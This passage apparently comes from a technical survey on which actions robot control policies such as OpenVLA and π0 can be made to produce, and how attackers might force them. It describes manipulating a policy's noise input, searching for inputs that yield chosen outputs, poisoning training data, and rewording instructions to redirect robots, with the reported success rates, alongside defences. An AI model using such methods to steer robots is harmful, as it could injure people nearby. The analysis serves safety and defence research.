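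Some designers give up full coverage deliberately. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the learner has only recorded data. It may greatly overestimate the value of an action that the data don't contain, and it can't correct the mistake by trying the action. Since it picks the actions with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick the overestimated ones. One remedy is to limit the latent command. In the example above, a learner that may only choose z between −2 and 2 can't leave the range from 0 to 0.2 radians.

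Wagenmaker and colleagues use a diffusion policy to restrict actions. They argue that a policy trained on the recorded data will turn any noise into an action like those in the data, so a second learner can choose the noise freely. Their method, DSRL, matched or beat the best existing methods on about half of ten simulated offline tasks. In a task with two cubes, it raised the success rate from 0 to 53 per cent, while the best alternative reached 36 per cent. Its success rate stayed at 0 in a giant maze and on one of the puzzles.

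The argument is convincing for the kind of noise used in training. But Wagenmaker and colleagues also note that the outputs needn't match the demonstrator's distribution if the noise comes from another source, and the next section covers a proof that unrestricted noise can reach any action. Resemblance to the data also doesn't make an action safe. The data includes a fast swing recorded in an empty room but not the backward movement that would free the stuck gripper.

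### Choosing the noise of a frozen policy

DSRL can also improve a policy while the robot practises. A small second network learns to choose the starting noise from the robot's observations, and the original weights stay frozen. The developer only needs to be able to set the noise and read the resulting action.

Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, found that an even simpler method often works. They draw random noise vectors, run the robot several times with each, and keep the vector that does best. The policy then starts from this "golden ticket" at every step instead of drawing fresh noise. The best vector beat fresh noise in 46 of 51 simulated and real tasks.

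The table gives results on real Franka arms. π0, a predecessor of the π0.5 model from the previous section, is a large VLA with a flow-matching action head. The other policies are smaller diffusion policies.

| Task | Method | Practice episodes | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a cube in a bowl | DSRL | about 40 | 20% | 90% |
| Turn on a toaster (π0) | DSRL | 80 | 25% | 90% |
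| Put a spoon on a plate (π0) | DSRL | 65 | 75% | 95% |
| Pick up a block | Golden ticket | 150 | 80% | 98% |
| Assemble a piston | Golden ticket | 61 | 60% | 88% |
| Pick up a banana | Golden ticket | 50 | 50% | 68% |
| Push a cup | Golden ticket | 50 | 40% | 100% |

Each success rate comes from only 10 to 50 attempts, so the exact gains are uncertain. But together with the simulation results, these rates show that frozen policies can do much better than their usual behaviour suggests.

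Some noise vectors can also make the policy perform much worse. While searching for a good block-picking vector, Patil and colleagues found one with which the arm succeeded in only 2 of 50 attempts. Missing a block is harmless, but someone who controls the noise could use the same search to look for harmful behaviour.

In another test, a simulated robot had to cross a field of obstacles. Patil and colleagues tried 300 fixed noise vectors, and a few took the robot along a successful route that appeared in none of the demonstrations. Each action may still have resembled those in the demonstrations, because familiar actions can form an unfamiliar route. Patil and colleagues stress that a noise vector can only bring out behaviour the frozen policy can already produce.

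The size of the noise space is a poor guide to how many distinct actions a policy can produce. Wagenmaker and colleagues expect many different noise inputs to give nearly the same action when the demonstrators all acted similarly, and *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) bases its learning method on this overlap.

Large gains don't require full coverage either. π0 outputs 50 actions of 32 numbers at a time, so its noise has 1,600 numbers. Patil and colleagues report that DSRL fails to improve π0 when it searches all 1,600, so it instead chooses 32 and repeats them 50 times. By the dimension count in the first section, the chunks that this repeated noise can produce from one observation have zero volume among all possible chunks. Even so, DSRL raised π0's success on one simulated task from about 20 to nearly 100 per cent. This is good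 evidence that the noise reaches some very useful actions, but it doesn't show that it reaches every feasible one.

### Why the robot may visit few states

A policy that can produce every action may still take the robot to only a thin set of states. In *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025) studied the states a robot can reach shortly after leaving a fixed starting state, under the policies that training produces. They proved that if an action consists of m numbers, these states concentrate around a surface with at most 2m + 1 dimensions, however many numbers describe the full state.

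The proof assumes that the state s changes at the rate

g(s) + h₁(s)a₁ + … + hₘ(s)aₘ

where g is the motion without any command and hᵢ is the direction in which the i-th command pushes the robot. Over a short time, the commands move the state along the m directions h₁ to hₘ. As the state moves, these directions change, and in the limit the proof considers, each command contributes one further direction. The motion without commands adds a curve, which makes 2m + 1. What remains is of the order of the elapsed time cubed, so the result only describes short periods.

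The assumptions are restrictive, and modern robot policies are far from meeting them. The robot's motion must have no randomness, and the policy is a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width. Training changes only the first layer, in steps that shrink towards zero, and the analysis replaces the network with an approximation that is linear in its weights. It also assumes access to the true value of each action.

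Tiwari and colleagues tested the bound on four simulated robots, using ordinary training and networks with one hidden layer. The estimated dimension of the visited states stayed below 2m + 1 in every case. One robot was a flat, two-legged cheetah with six joint torques, for which the bound is 13. Its state is described by 18 numbers, which give its position, tilt and joint angles and the speed of each, so the bound excludes most of its state space.

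For many arms, the bound excludes nothing. A seven-joint arm under torque control, for example, has 14 state variables, and the bound is 15. The bound could restrict such an arm only if the state also included other things, such as the objects on the bench.

Another test shows why a thin set of states isn't a safety guarantee. The system had 3 to 10 state variables and a single command input, and a suitable sequence of commands could drive it to any state. Under 1,000 randomly drawn policies, the states it visited had an estimated dimension of at most 3. But these policies responded to the system's true state. Someone who feeds a surjective policy false observations can choose the sequence of commands, and so could drive the system to any state. A thin set can also include dangerous states.

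### All feasible actions and no others

Wide coverage creates an obvious safety risk, because someone who can set the latent command can choose any action the policy covers without having to find a deceptive camera image. Theile and colleagues' ideal of covering all feasible actions and no others is a reasonable answer. A feasible action breaks no constraint and leaves a safe way to continue, so covering more of them does not make any forbidden action reachable. But this protection is only as good as the list of constraints, which may omit hazards such as knives or power sockets.

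A continuous network can't fully achieve this ideal when the feasible set has separate pieces. In the example with the post, a policy that outputs −1 for one value of the latent command z and 1 for another must output 0 for some value in between, and 0 steers into the post. Training can make the crossing from −1 to 1 very steep. If z ranges from −1 to 1 and only values between −0.005 and 0.005 produce infeasible actions, random draws will hit those values 0.5 per cent of the time, but someone who chooses z deliberately can hit them every time. A designer could avoid the crossing by giving up one side of the post, which loses coverage, or by adding a switch that selects a side, which makes the network discontinuous.

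Theile and colleagues acknowledge that their trained feasibility policy isn't surjective and gives no strict safety guarantee. It produces some infeasible actions, and it can miss feasible ones near the edge of the feasible set because its density estimates are smoothed. For the simulated arm, they eliminated violations by adding a check after the network that stopped the arm whenever a command was infeasible. This version also earned the highest reward. The aircraft had no such fallback because it can't stop in mid-air.

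## Do real robot policies meet the conditions of the surjectivity theorem?

Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem applies to a stack of transformer layers whose input vectors can take any value. A real policy also has an encoder, which turns sensor readings into those vectors, and a head, which turns the final vectors into commands. Either part can limit the commands the policy can produce, even if the stack between them is surjective.

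Four documented designs show how much this matters: the humanoid controller cited with the theorem, the token-based OpenVLA, a version of OpenVLA with a regression head, and π0, which starts from noise. The derivations in this section are original, but they rely on a result by Jiang and Haghtalab, who proved that in stacks with pre-layer normalization, each output vector lies within a fixed distance C of the input vector at the same position.

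### A linear encoder and head

In the simplest complete policy, the encoder multiplies the observation o by a matrix E, the stack adds a shift r(o) of length at most C, and the head multiplies the result by a matrix H:

action = H(Eo + r(o)) = HEo + Hr(o)

Suppose the observation can be arbitrarily large and enters at the position where the head reads the action, and that no normalization follows the last layer. Then a policy whose actions have k numbers can produce every action if and only if the matrix HE has rank k, which means that HEo alone can equal any list of k numbers.

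If the rank is k, a linear formula gives an observation o with HEo = u for any u. The action is then u plus a bounded continuous shift, and the fixed-point argument behind Theorem 3.1 shows that every action has a preimage. If the rank is lower, some combination of the commands depends only on the shift, so it is bounded.

For example, a network might have three internal numbers and two sensor readings. The encoder writes the readings into the first two internal numbers, and the head takes its two commands from the first and the third. HE has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so its rank is 1. The first command can take any value. The second command contains only what the layers write into the third number, so it stays between −1.5 and 1.5 if C is 1.5.

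The product of two random matrices almost always has rank k if the observation and the internal vectors each have at least k numbers. So the theorem's conclusion still holds with a linear encoder and head.

The policy for the humanoid robot Digit comes closest to this design, because its newest observation enters at the position from which the policy reads the next action. The policy's internal vectors are also much longer than its list of commands. However, Radosavovic and colleagues use an MLP with two hidden layers of 512 units to encode observations, and another with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units to produce actions.

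An MLP encoder placed before a surjective layer can make about half of the commands unreachable. The damping layer from the second section, x − 1.5x/(1 + |x|), is surjective. But if an encoder first turns o into |o|, which takes only two ReLU units, the layer never receives a negative number and its output never falls below about −0.05. A command of −2.8 then has no preimage, while 2.8 has two, o = 4 and o = −4. Nothing suggests that Digit's trained encoder behaves like this, but the theorem doesn't rule it out, so someone would have to examine the weights to check.

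The policy can't move the four motors in Digit's toes. Radosavovic and colleagues didn't train it to control them, and software holds them at default positions whatever the network outputs.

### A normalization just before the head

Many transformers normalize once more after the last layer. Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA, does this in its public code. Jiang and Haghtalab show that a normalized vector of d numbers has length √d before the trained scale and shift, so a transformer with this final normalization is not surjective onto the full output space.

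If the vector has 64 numbers, its length is 8. A linear head computes each joint command as a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. Suppose the weights for one joint, with the trained scale folded in, form a vector of length 0.1. The weighted sum then can't exceed 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 in either direction, so the command stays within 0.8 of a fixed centre for every input. If the centre is 0 radians, no image, instruction or joint reading can make this policy command 2.8 radians.

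The limits for several joints can also interact. If the weight vectors for two joints have length 0.1 and are perpendicular, the two commands always lie in a disc of radius 0.8. The policy may turn either joint by almost 0.8 radians, but it can't turn both that far at once.

A developer can calculate this guarantee from the weights in seconds, without verification software. It is an exception to the claim that training can't make an output impossible, since training sets the weights that determine the bound. But nothing in ordinary training keeps the bound tight. Training makes the weights large enough to reproduce the demonstrations, and the bound is looser for wider networks. With 4,096 numbers, the width of the Llama 2 model in OpenVLA, the normalized vector has length 64, and the same weights would allow commands up to 6.4 radians from the centre. A developer who wants to rely on this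 bound for protection would have to restrict the head's weights deliberately.

### Reading actions where no image enters

*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) replaces OpenVLA's token output with an MLP that outputs continuous numbers. In simulation, the resulting model, OpenVLA-OFT, predicts eight steps of seven numbers each in one pass. The images, the instruction and the joint readings each have their own positions in the input sequence. The model produces the actions at extra positions, which receive "empty action embeddings" as input.

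Theorem 4.2 depends on the observation entering at the position where the policy reads its action, because the residual connection then carries it to the output. In OpenVLA-OFT, the residual connection at that position carries a fixed vector e instead. Images can change the output only through attention, which adds a bounded amount. By the inequality, the features the head receives lie within C of e, whatever the camera shows. Kim and colleagues let every position attend to every other, including later ones, but this doesn't affect the bound, because the attention weights still sum to one.

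With a single internal number, e = 0 and C = 1.5, no image can move the feature outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5. The images may not reach all of that range, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they reach more than one point in it.

OpenVLA-OFT therefore can't produce every list of 56 real numbers. Llama 2's final normalization also bounds the features, because the MLP replaces the output layer that comes after the normalization. Neither bound is evidence that the robot is safe. C sums contributions from every layer and the head can enlarge the result, so the possible commands could easily exceed the robot's limits.

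Newer models have kept the parallel design. In *LEEVLA* (2026), an MLP computes continuous actions from the language model's last-layer features. *MIRTH* (2026) uses a two-layer head to turn the features at each action position into a continuous action vector. If those positions start from fixed vectors, as in OpenVLA-OFT, the same bound applies.

The original OpenVLA generates its actions one token at a time. It predicts each action token at the position of the token before it, whose stored vector comes from a finite vocabulary, so again no image enters at that position. Unlike the policy in Theorem 4.2, OpenVLA also receives no new observation between outputs. It generates seven tokens in a row from one image and one instruction. An image that produces the desired first token may produce the wrong second one, and the attacker cannot supply a new image to correct it.

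An attacker who controls the image can't freely choose the vectors even at the image's own positions. OpenVLA's vision encoder turns an image's 150,528 numbers into 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 1,048,576 numbers in total. By the dimension count in the first section, the vectors that images can produce have zero volume in the space of vectors the theorem allows. This doesn't rule out any seven-number action, but input vectors found with the theorem will almost certainly not correspond to an image.

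For a real two-armed robot, Kim and colleagues added a step inside the vision encoder that departs from the theorem's conditions in another way. The step multiplies each visual feature by 1 + γ, where γ depends on the instruction, but the theorem requires a residual connection that carries its input unchanged. A γ of −1 would erase the feature. An exact −1 practically never occurs, so the step doesn't reduce the dimension of the signal. But if 1 + γ is close to zero, only a very large feature would still have much effect after this step.

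### Inputs with limits

Digit receives its observation at the right position, but its sensors can't produce arbitrarily large readings. Suppose a stack's possible input vectors fill a ball of radius R around zero, and the stack moves each vector by a distance of at most C. If R is at least C, the stack's outputs include every vector within R − C of zero and none farther than R + C from zero.

The outer limit follows from the triangle inequality. For the inner limit, take a target y of length at most R − C. The function F(x) = y − r(x) never gives a vector longer than R, so it maps the ball of inputs into itself. As in the proof of Theorem 3.1, F therefore has a fixed point in the ball, and that input produces y.

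If R = 10 and C = 4, the stack can produce every vector of length up to 6 and none longer than 14. Whether it can produce vectors with lengths between 6 and 14 depends on the stack. For example, a stack that shrinks every input by 40 per cent produces nothing longer than 6, while one that enlarges every input by 40 per cent produces vectors as long as 14, though neither moves any input by more than 4. For the cancelling layer from earlier sections, with inputs from −10 to 10, R and C are both 10, so the only guaranteed output is 0, which is also the only output the layer produces.

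The same result holds for commands in a policy with a linear encoder and head. R then describes the commands that HEo can produce alone, and C is the largest change the layers can make to a command. The theorem guarantees that 2.8 radians is reachable from real sensor readings only if R − C is at least 2.8.

For deep networks, this guarantee probably doesn't cover any outputs. In a network as wide as Digit's, normalized vectors have a length of √192, or about 13.9, if the trained scale is 1 and the shift is 0. If the matrix V preserves lengths, attention can add a vector of length up to 13.9 in each block, or about 55 in total over four blocks, before counting the MLPs. An input vector whose entries are around 1 is only about 13.9 long, so R − C is negative and the argument doesn't guarantee that any output is reachable.

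The dangerous command may still be reachable, depending on what the network has learned. The theorem does not account for learning, so it cannot be used to determine whether the command is reachable. This is a strong reason to study each policy over its operating domain.

### Starting from noise

π0 has a second input that is much closer to what the theorem assumes. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe a policy that begins with a chunk of 50 random actions drawn from a bell curve. At each of ten steps, the network computes a velocity v from the current chunk and the observation, and software applies

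new chunk = old chunk + 0.1 × v(old chunk, observation)

Assume that v is continuous and its length never exceeds some number B. Each step then adds a bounded continuous term to its input, so the proof of Theorem 3.1 shows that every step is surjective. The sequence of ten steps is therefore surjective too. So for *every* observation, including an ordinary picture of the bench, any chosen chunk of actions has some starting noise that leads to it.

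For fixed noise, no image can produce a chunk farther than B from that noise, because each of the ten steps moves the chunk by at most 0.1 × B. For example, if B = 3 and the noise for a single command is −1, the result lies between −4 and 2 whatever the camera shows, so it can't be 2.8.

Someone who sets the noise can always produce the command 2.8 on the first attempt, using a noise value between −0.2 and 5.8. If the observation keeps the velocity at −3 throughout, the value they need is 5.8. A random draw from the standard normal distribution is that large about three times in a billion, so an ordinary user would almost never see the command.

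Jiang and Haghtalab reach the same conclusion for image generators that use deterministic steps, noting that the velocity network usually begins with a normalization. That isn't quite enough for transformers, because the residual connection carries the original noise past the first normalization, so the velocity can grow with the noise. If v were −10x, the first step would give x − x = 0 for every starting noise. A normalization just before a linear output layer would prevent this by bounding the velocity, just as it bounded the joint commands above. Whether the result holds for π0 therefore depends on whether its *action expert*, the part of the network that computes the velocity, has this final normalization.

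The result also assumes unlimited noise. If a learning method keeps the noise within R of zero, only actions within R − B of zero are guaranteed to be reachable, by the same argument as for sensors.

The update rule that Black and colleagues give contains no clipping. Suppose software clipped the command to the range from −1 to 1 after every step, and the velocity were again −3. A command starting at 1 would fall by 0.3 per step, reach −1 after seven steps and stay there. A larger starting value wouldn't help, because the first clip would cut it to 1. Every noise value would end at −1. If software clips only once, after the last step, the policy can still produce every command between −1 and 1, given the right noise.

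*Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces the random starting chunk with one constructed from the robot's recently executed actions, so there is no noise for anyone to choose. If the policy starts from those actions unchanged and its velocity is bounded, each new chunk lies within B of the previous one. Jiang and Haghtalab prove the same restriction for transformers that receive their own outputs as inputs. With B = 3, a command can't jump from −2.8 to 2.8 between one chunk and the next, but it could get there in two chunks. The restriction therefore slows an attacker who controls the images but doesn't permanently exclude any command.

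A policy can also have two kinds of output with different ranges. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a successor to π0 that is trained to predict both action tokens and continuous actions. Its action expert outputs joint angles and gripper commands without receiving the tokens as input, so a limit built into the tokens would not limit the robot's movements.

Removing the noise input seems to reduce performance only slightly. Kim and colleagues found that a regression head did about as well as a diffusion head and ran faster. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared regression and flow matching on the same base network and a real single-arm robot. When the policies commanded changes in joint angle, flow matching scored 95.9 on average and regression 88.0. When they commanded changes in gripper position, flow matching scored 91.4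 and regression 89.6. A developer worried about manipulated noise could therefore remove that input, though protecting the software that draws the noise may be easier.

### Squashing, clipping and bins

Many policies end with a fixed step that keeps commands within limits. One function used for this is tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If the head computes 2.9 × tanh(x), an x of about 2.02 gives a command of 2.8 radians. When x can take any value, the policy can produce every command between −2.9 and 2.9 radians, except the limits themselves.

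Clipping x to the same range also includes the limits and makes them especially easy to produce. Only x = 2.8 gives 2.8, but every x from 2.9 upwards gives 2.9. A large error inside the network is therefore likely to produce the most extreme permitted command.

The order of the steps matters here too. If a final normalization keeps x between −0.8 and 0.8 before the tanh is applied, 2.9 × tanh(x) never exceeds about 1.93, although the formula appears to allow commands up to 2.9.

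OpenVLA has 256⁷ possible actions, about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, all within limits taken from the training data. *OpenVLA* sets these limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles, whereas an earlier model used the smallest and largest recorded values. The change was meant to keep a few outliers from making the bins too coarse, but it also affects safety. Even a single violent movement in the recordings would have had a token under the earlier rule, but the percentile limits leave such rare extremes without one, so no image can elicit them in a single step.

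This protection depends on the data. If 2 per cent of the recorded movements were violent and all in the same direction, the limits would include at least some of them. OpenVLA-OFT also lacks this protection, because its MLP outputs normalized actions and can produce a value such as 1.5, outside the training range of −1 to 1, unless software clips the result.

### Action tokens that can never win

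Even within these limits, greedy decoding may be unable to produce some tokens. A token head stores a vector h for each token and scores the token by the dot product b · h, where b is the network's final feature vector. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score.

Suppose four tokens have vectors at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a fifth has the vector at the centre, (0, 0). The centre token's score is 0 for every b. The highest corner score is |b₁| + |b₂|, which is positive unless b is zero, when all five tokens tie. The centre token can therefore never have the single highest score, even if the transformer can produce every b.

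A token can never win outright if and only if its vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab give a stricter condition that guarantees that a token can win, which is that its vector's dot product with itself exceeds its dot product with every other token's vector. Setting b to a large enough multiple of that vector then makes the token almost certain. A token can fail this test and still win. For example, (0, 1) fails against (3, 2) because its dot product with itself is 1 and its dot product with (3, 2) is 2. But if b is (−1, 0), the scores are 0 and −3, so (0, 1) wins.

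This probably makes few of OpenVLA's actions impossible. Its 256 action tokens have vectors of 4,096 numbers, and with so many dimensions, one of them is very unlikely to be a weighted average of the other 255. But the action tokens replace only the 256 least used entries in Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000, so to be chosen, each must also score higher than all the remaining word tokens. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, some action tokens might never score highest. A word token might also score highest at an action position, so the software that decodes actions needs a rule for that case.

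A losing token would protect very little anyway, because an attacker could use the token for a neighbouring bin instead.

Images may not be able to produce a suitable b, because OpenVLA's features start from a stored vector e. If e has length 10 and the layers shift it by at most 4, its direction changes by at most about 24 degrees. Apart from its trained scale, the final normalization changes the vector's length but not its direction. No image can then produce a token that has the highest score only in directions outside that range. But the layers of a model as deep as Llama 2 can probably shift the vector by more than the length of e, in which case this argument doesn't rule out any tokens.

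### The same outputs can mean different movements

The movements a robot can make depend on how software interprets the policy's outputs. Feng and colleagues distinguish two ways of interpreting a chunk of position changes. *Step-wise* changes add up because each starts from the previous target, while *chunk-wise* changes all start from the robot's position at the beginning of the chunk.

Suppose every output of a network lies between −0.05 and 0.05 radians and a chunk has 50 steps. The same network can place the last target up to 2.5 radians from the start with step-wise changes, but can place no target more than 0.05 radians from the start with chunk-wise changes.

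Feng and colleagues found that chunk-wise changes also worked better on a real arm, by more than 10 per cent on average over three tasks. They explain this by showing that step-wise changes can amplify the total prediction error in a chunk by a factor of about (2k + 1)/π, where k is the number of steps. For 50 steps the factor is about 32, while chunk-wise changes don't amplify the error. So chunk-wise changes perform better and also give the tighter limit on movement within a chunk.

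A policy that outputs gripper poses instead of joint angles can't control where the arm's elbow goes, even if it can output every pose. A gripper's position and orientation take six numbers, but a Franka arm has seven joints, so many arrangements of the arm give the same pose. Separate software, called an inverse kinematics solver, sets which arrangement the arm uses. Near certain arrangements, called singularities, a small change in pose requires a very large joint movement, so a tight limit on gripper commands doesn't guarantee a tight limit on the joints.

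### Ranges by design

In the table, B is the largest possible velocity of a flow-matching policy, and "fixed" means an attacker can't change the input.

| Design | Inputs that vary | Possible raw outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear encoder and head, no final normalization | Unlimited observations at the position where the head reads | Every action, if HE has rank k |
| Transformer stack alone, R = 10 and C = 4 | Vectors up to length 10 | Everything up to length 6, nothing beyond 14 |
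| Digit | Joint and motion readings, previous actions | Depends on the trained encoder and head; never the toe motors |
| Linear head after a final normalization | Anything | Each command within a fixed distance of its centre, 0.8 in the example |
| OpenVLA | Images and instructions | At most 256⁷ actions, all within the training-data limits |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Images, instructions and joint readings | A bounded set whose size depends on the weights |
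| π0, if the velocity is bounded | Noise, with any fixed observation | Every chunk of actions |
| π0, if the velocity is bounded | Images, with fixed noise | Only chunks within B of the noise |
| Δ Flow Matching, if the velocity is bounded and the start is unaltered | Images, with fixed recent actions | Only chunks within B of the recent actions |
| Any surjective network followed by tanh | The network's full input set | Every command strictly inside the limits |
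| Any surjective network followed by one final clip | The network's full input set | Every command inside the limits, and the limits themselves |

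## Can an input that produces a chosen action be found and shown to a robot?

Some of the designs in the previous section can produce a dangerous command. To make a robot carry it out, an attacker needs an input that produces the command, a computation that finds this input, and a way to present it to the robot's sensors. An attacker may have some of these without the others. The cancelling layer's dangerous input, 12.8, is easy to calculate, but a sensor that stops at 10 can't deliver it. An input can also be easy to present but hard to find. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous movement only when its instruction contains one particular string of 20 letters and spaces. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings, and checking them all at a billion per second would take more than a trillion years.

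### Searching for inputs to GPT-2

Jiang and Haghtalab ran a search of this kind on GPT-2. They chose 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, which GPT-2 can't have seen in training, and 25 strings of random words, of length 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50. For each token in a text, their program started with a vector of zeros and adjusted it in 200 small steps, each meant to bring GPT-2's output closer to the target. It then fixed that vector and moved on to the next token.

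The program found inputs for all 45 texts, taking about 10 seconds per token on an A100 graphics processor, or around eight and a half minutes for a 50-token string. It even found inputs for the random strings, which GPT-2 would practically never write in ordinary use, so the search evidently doesn't need a plausible target. Jiang and Haghtalab note that the search is a heuristic and could fail on other texts.

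The search found free internal vectors, which nobody can type as text. GPT-2 stores one vector for each of its roughly 50,000 tokens, but the search isn't limited to those vectors. This probably makes the search much easier, because the residual connection gives each free vector a direct route to the output. Images have no such route in OpenVLA. Jiang and Haghtalab didn't test a robot.

### What a robot's sensors allow

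Training may leave some outputs very hard to reach. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that such outputs may require very large or highly unusual inputs, and they regard this as an opening for attackers, who can search for those inputs. An attacker can still show a robot unusual images, but can't use the arbitrarily large inputs the theorem allows, because an ordinary colour pixel consists of three whole numbers from 0 to 255.

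How much of the image the attacker controls probably matters more. A printed picture that fills 50 by 50 pixels of OpenVLA's 224 by 224 pixel image sets 7,500 numbers, about 5 per cent of the total. An action has only seven numbers, so the dimension count from the first section doesn't rule out any single action.

The count does restrict long sequences. A policy that outputs seven numbers 50 times a second produces 21,000 numbers in a minute. Suppose the robot sees one still picture for that minute, everything else in the scene is fixed, and small changes to the picture would cause only proportionate changes in the movement. Then the sequences that pictures can cause have zero volume among all possible minute-long sequences. A video, the example Jiang and Haghtalab use, would avoid this limit. An attacker also may not care about the exact sequence, since many different swings could hit the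 same person.

Joint sensors restrict the attacker further if the policy uses them. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that some VLAs take only images and an instruction, while others also receive joint positions or the gripper's pose. In the one-number example from the second section, the commands 2.8 and then −2.8 required an observation of 4 followed by one of −2.3 or lower. If these were readings from the base joint of a Franka arm, the attacker couldn't cause them by moving the arm, because the joint stops at about 2.9 radians and at top speed turns only 0.05 radians between two commands. The attacker would have to falsify the sensor's readings. The survey lists attacks that inject signals directly into a robot's sensors, but these require different access than holding a picture up to a camera.

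The joint readings can also expose a manipulated image. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) use the joint angles, the arm's shape and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear in the picture. They compare this with where the policy's own visual features place the arm, and treat a large mismatch as a sign of an attack. In simulation, the method detected attacks on OpenVLA and π0 and improved the policies' success under attack. It also helped on a real WidowX arm. When they altered attacks to evade the check, the attacks became less effective. However, the check wouldn't detect a misleading instruction if the image were unaltered.

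### Keeping control as the robot moves

Each action changes what the robot observes next, so an attacker who prepares inputs in advance has to predict how the robot will move. An attacker who instead waits to see the movement has very little time to find the next input. At 10 seconds per vector, the GPT-2 search would be about 500 times too slow to keep up with a policy that acts 50 times a second.

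Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, derive a bound on how errors build up. They compare the robot with an imagined controller that would achieve the attacker's goal. Let εₖ be the difference, at step k, between the policy's action and the action this controller would take in the same state. After K steps, the robot's distance from the controller's own path is at most

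L × (αᴷ⁻¹ε₀ + αᴷ⁻²ε₁ + … + εₖ₋₁), with the last term being the error at step K − 1.

L measures how strongly a change in the action affects the next state, and α measures how much an existing error can grow in one step. Suppose L is 1 and the policy's action is wrong by 1 millimetre at each of 50 steps. The final error is at most 50 millimetres if α is 1, and at most about 1.16 metres if α is 1.1. In the second case, the error in the first step alone can contribute up to about 107 millimetres.

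The bound is pessimistic because it does not account for the policy's ability to correct mistakes. A policy trained to pick up a bowl will usually reach for the bowl even if its gripper has drifted a little. These corrections help an attacker who wants the robot to perform a task it already knows, but they don't help, and may even hinder, someone who wants it to follow an exact sequence of unfamiliar movements.

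Even when a policy outputs the chosen command, the robot may not move as intended. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) reports that real robots often move differently from a VLA's commands even without an added disturbance, and that the error depends on the robot's current state and recent motion. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) describes how a locked joint or extra friction can change the movement while the command stays the same. These differences make precise control harder for an attacker but also provide another way to cause failure. In *ExecGap* (2026), attacks led VLAs to issue commands that looked reasonable but that the robot couldn't carry out well, both in simulation and on real robots.

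### What attacks on VLAs have achieved

Making a robot fail at its task is much easier than making it do something specific. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, tested both kinds of attack on the models OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs its actions as tokens. The simulated tests used LIBERO, a standard collection of tabletop tasks, and the real ones used a Franka arm. The percentages below are averages over four groups of simulated tasks, or over trials on the real arm.

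| Result | Simulation | Real arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The task fails | OpenVLA 100%, SpatialVLA 55%, π0-fast 25% | π0-fast 42.5% |
| The arm stays still | OpenVLA 95%, SpatialVLA 73%, π0-fast 60% | π0-fast 20%, after tampering with its training data |
| The policy holds one chosen action | OpenVLA 79%, SpatialVLA 7%, π0-fast 0% | Not tested |
| The arm performs a chosen long sequence, after tampering with the training data | OpenVLA 75%, SpatialVLA 52%, π0-fast 48% | π0-fast 50% |

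The task-failure rates include failures that would have happened without the attack, so the 42.5 per cent rate on the real arm is hard to interpret. A tampered version of the same model failed 40 per cent of its ordinary tasks on that arm even when nothing triggered the attack. Unless the untampered model is much more reliable, the attack may have added little. In one trial, the arm lost control and crashed into a rubbish bin, which shows that a failure can be more dangerous than a dropped object.

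The evidence on forcing a single chosen action is indirect. According to Puthumanaillam and colleagues, earlier work made OpenVLA output chosen low-level actions and keep outputting them as the images changed. Li, Zhao and colleagues repeated this attack on all three models, but counted it as successful when the arm stayed still, so their figures don't measure how often an attacker could force a fast movement.

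The long sequences come closest to what Theorem 4.2 guarantees, but they provide little evidence about a normally trained policy because the attackers had taught the models those sequences by tampering with the training data. Li, Zhao and colleagues chose this approach because it can add new behaviour to a model. Even so, the average success rate fell to 28 per cent on the group of longer and more varied tasks.

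Puthumanaillam and colleagues have since shown that attackers can make a robot complete a different task of their choosing by changing only the written instruction, using wording that doesn't mention that task. In simulation, the success rate across nine VLAs ranged from 82.8 per cent for VLA-0 to 97.5 per cent for π0.5, and was above 90 per cent for seven of them. They also redirected policies on a real SO-100 arm.

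This is strong evidence that an attacker can choose what a VLA does, but only from tasks it can already complete. Puthumanaillam and colleagues counted only episodes in which the policy completed both the original task and the attacker's task when asked plainly. OpenVLA completed the attacker's task in 69.4 per cent of episodes when asked plainly, so its 91.8 per cent attack success rate doesn't apply to the rest. Putting a bowl in the wrong place is also very different from swinging an arm at full speed, and none of these success rates measures how fast or forceful the movements were.

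Automatically replacing each instruction with the closest one on a list of approved tasks cut the attack's success rate on π0.5 from 95.1 to 7.4 per cent in one group of tasks. The model kept 94.2 per cent of its normal performance. This defence works because a list of tasks can be short, whereas nobody can list every acceptable camera image.

### Extreme actions without an attacker

Robots also meet unfamiliar inputs by accident. Most robustness tests would miss a violent movement caused by such an input, because they usually record only whether the robot completes its task. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) examines how three VLAs moved during simulated tasks that they completed, under changes to the camera angle, lighting, background, object positions, robot's starting position, wording of the instruction and sensor noise.

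One of their measures is *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. They calculate it from four successive positions of the gripper:

jerk = (x₄ − 3x₃ + 3x₂ − x₁) / (time between positions)³

If a gripper's position is recorded ten times a second, and the gripper stays still for three readings and is 1 centimetre away at the fourth, its jerk is 10 metres per second cubed. Higham and colleagues also measured how far the arm travelled, how long it took and how much the gripper opened and closed.

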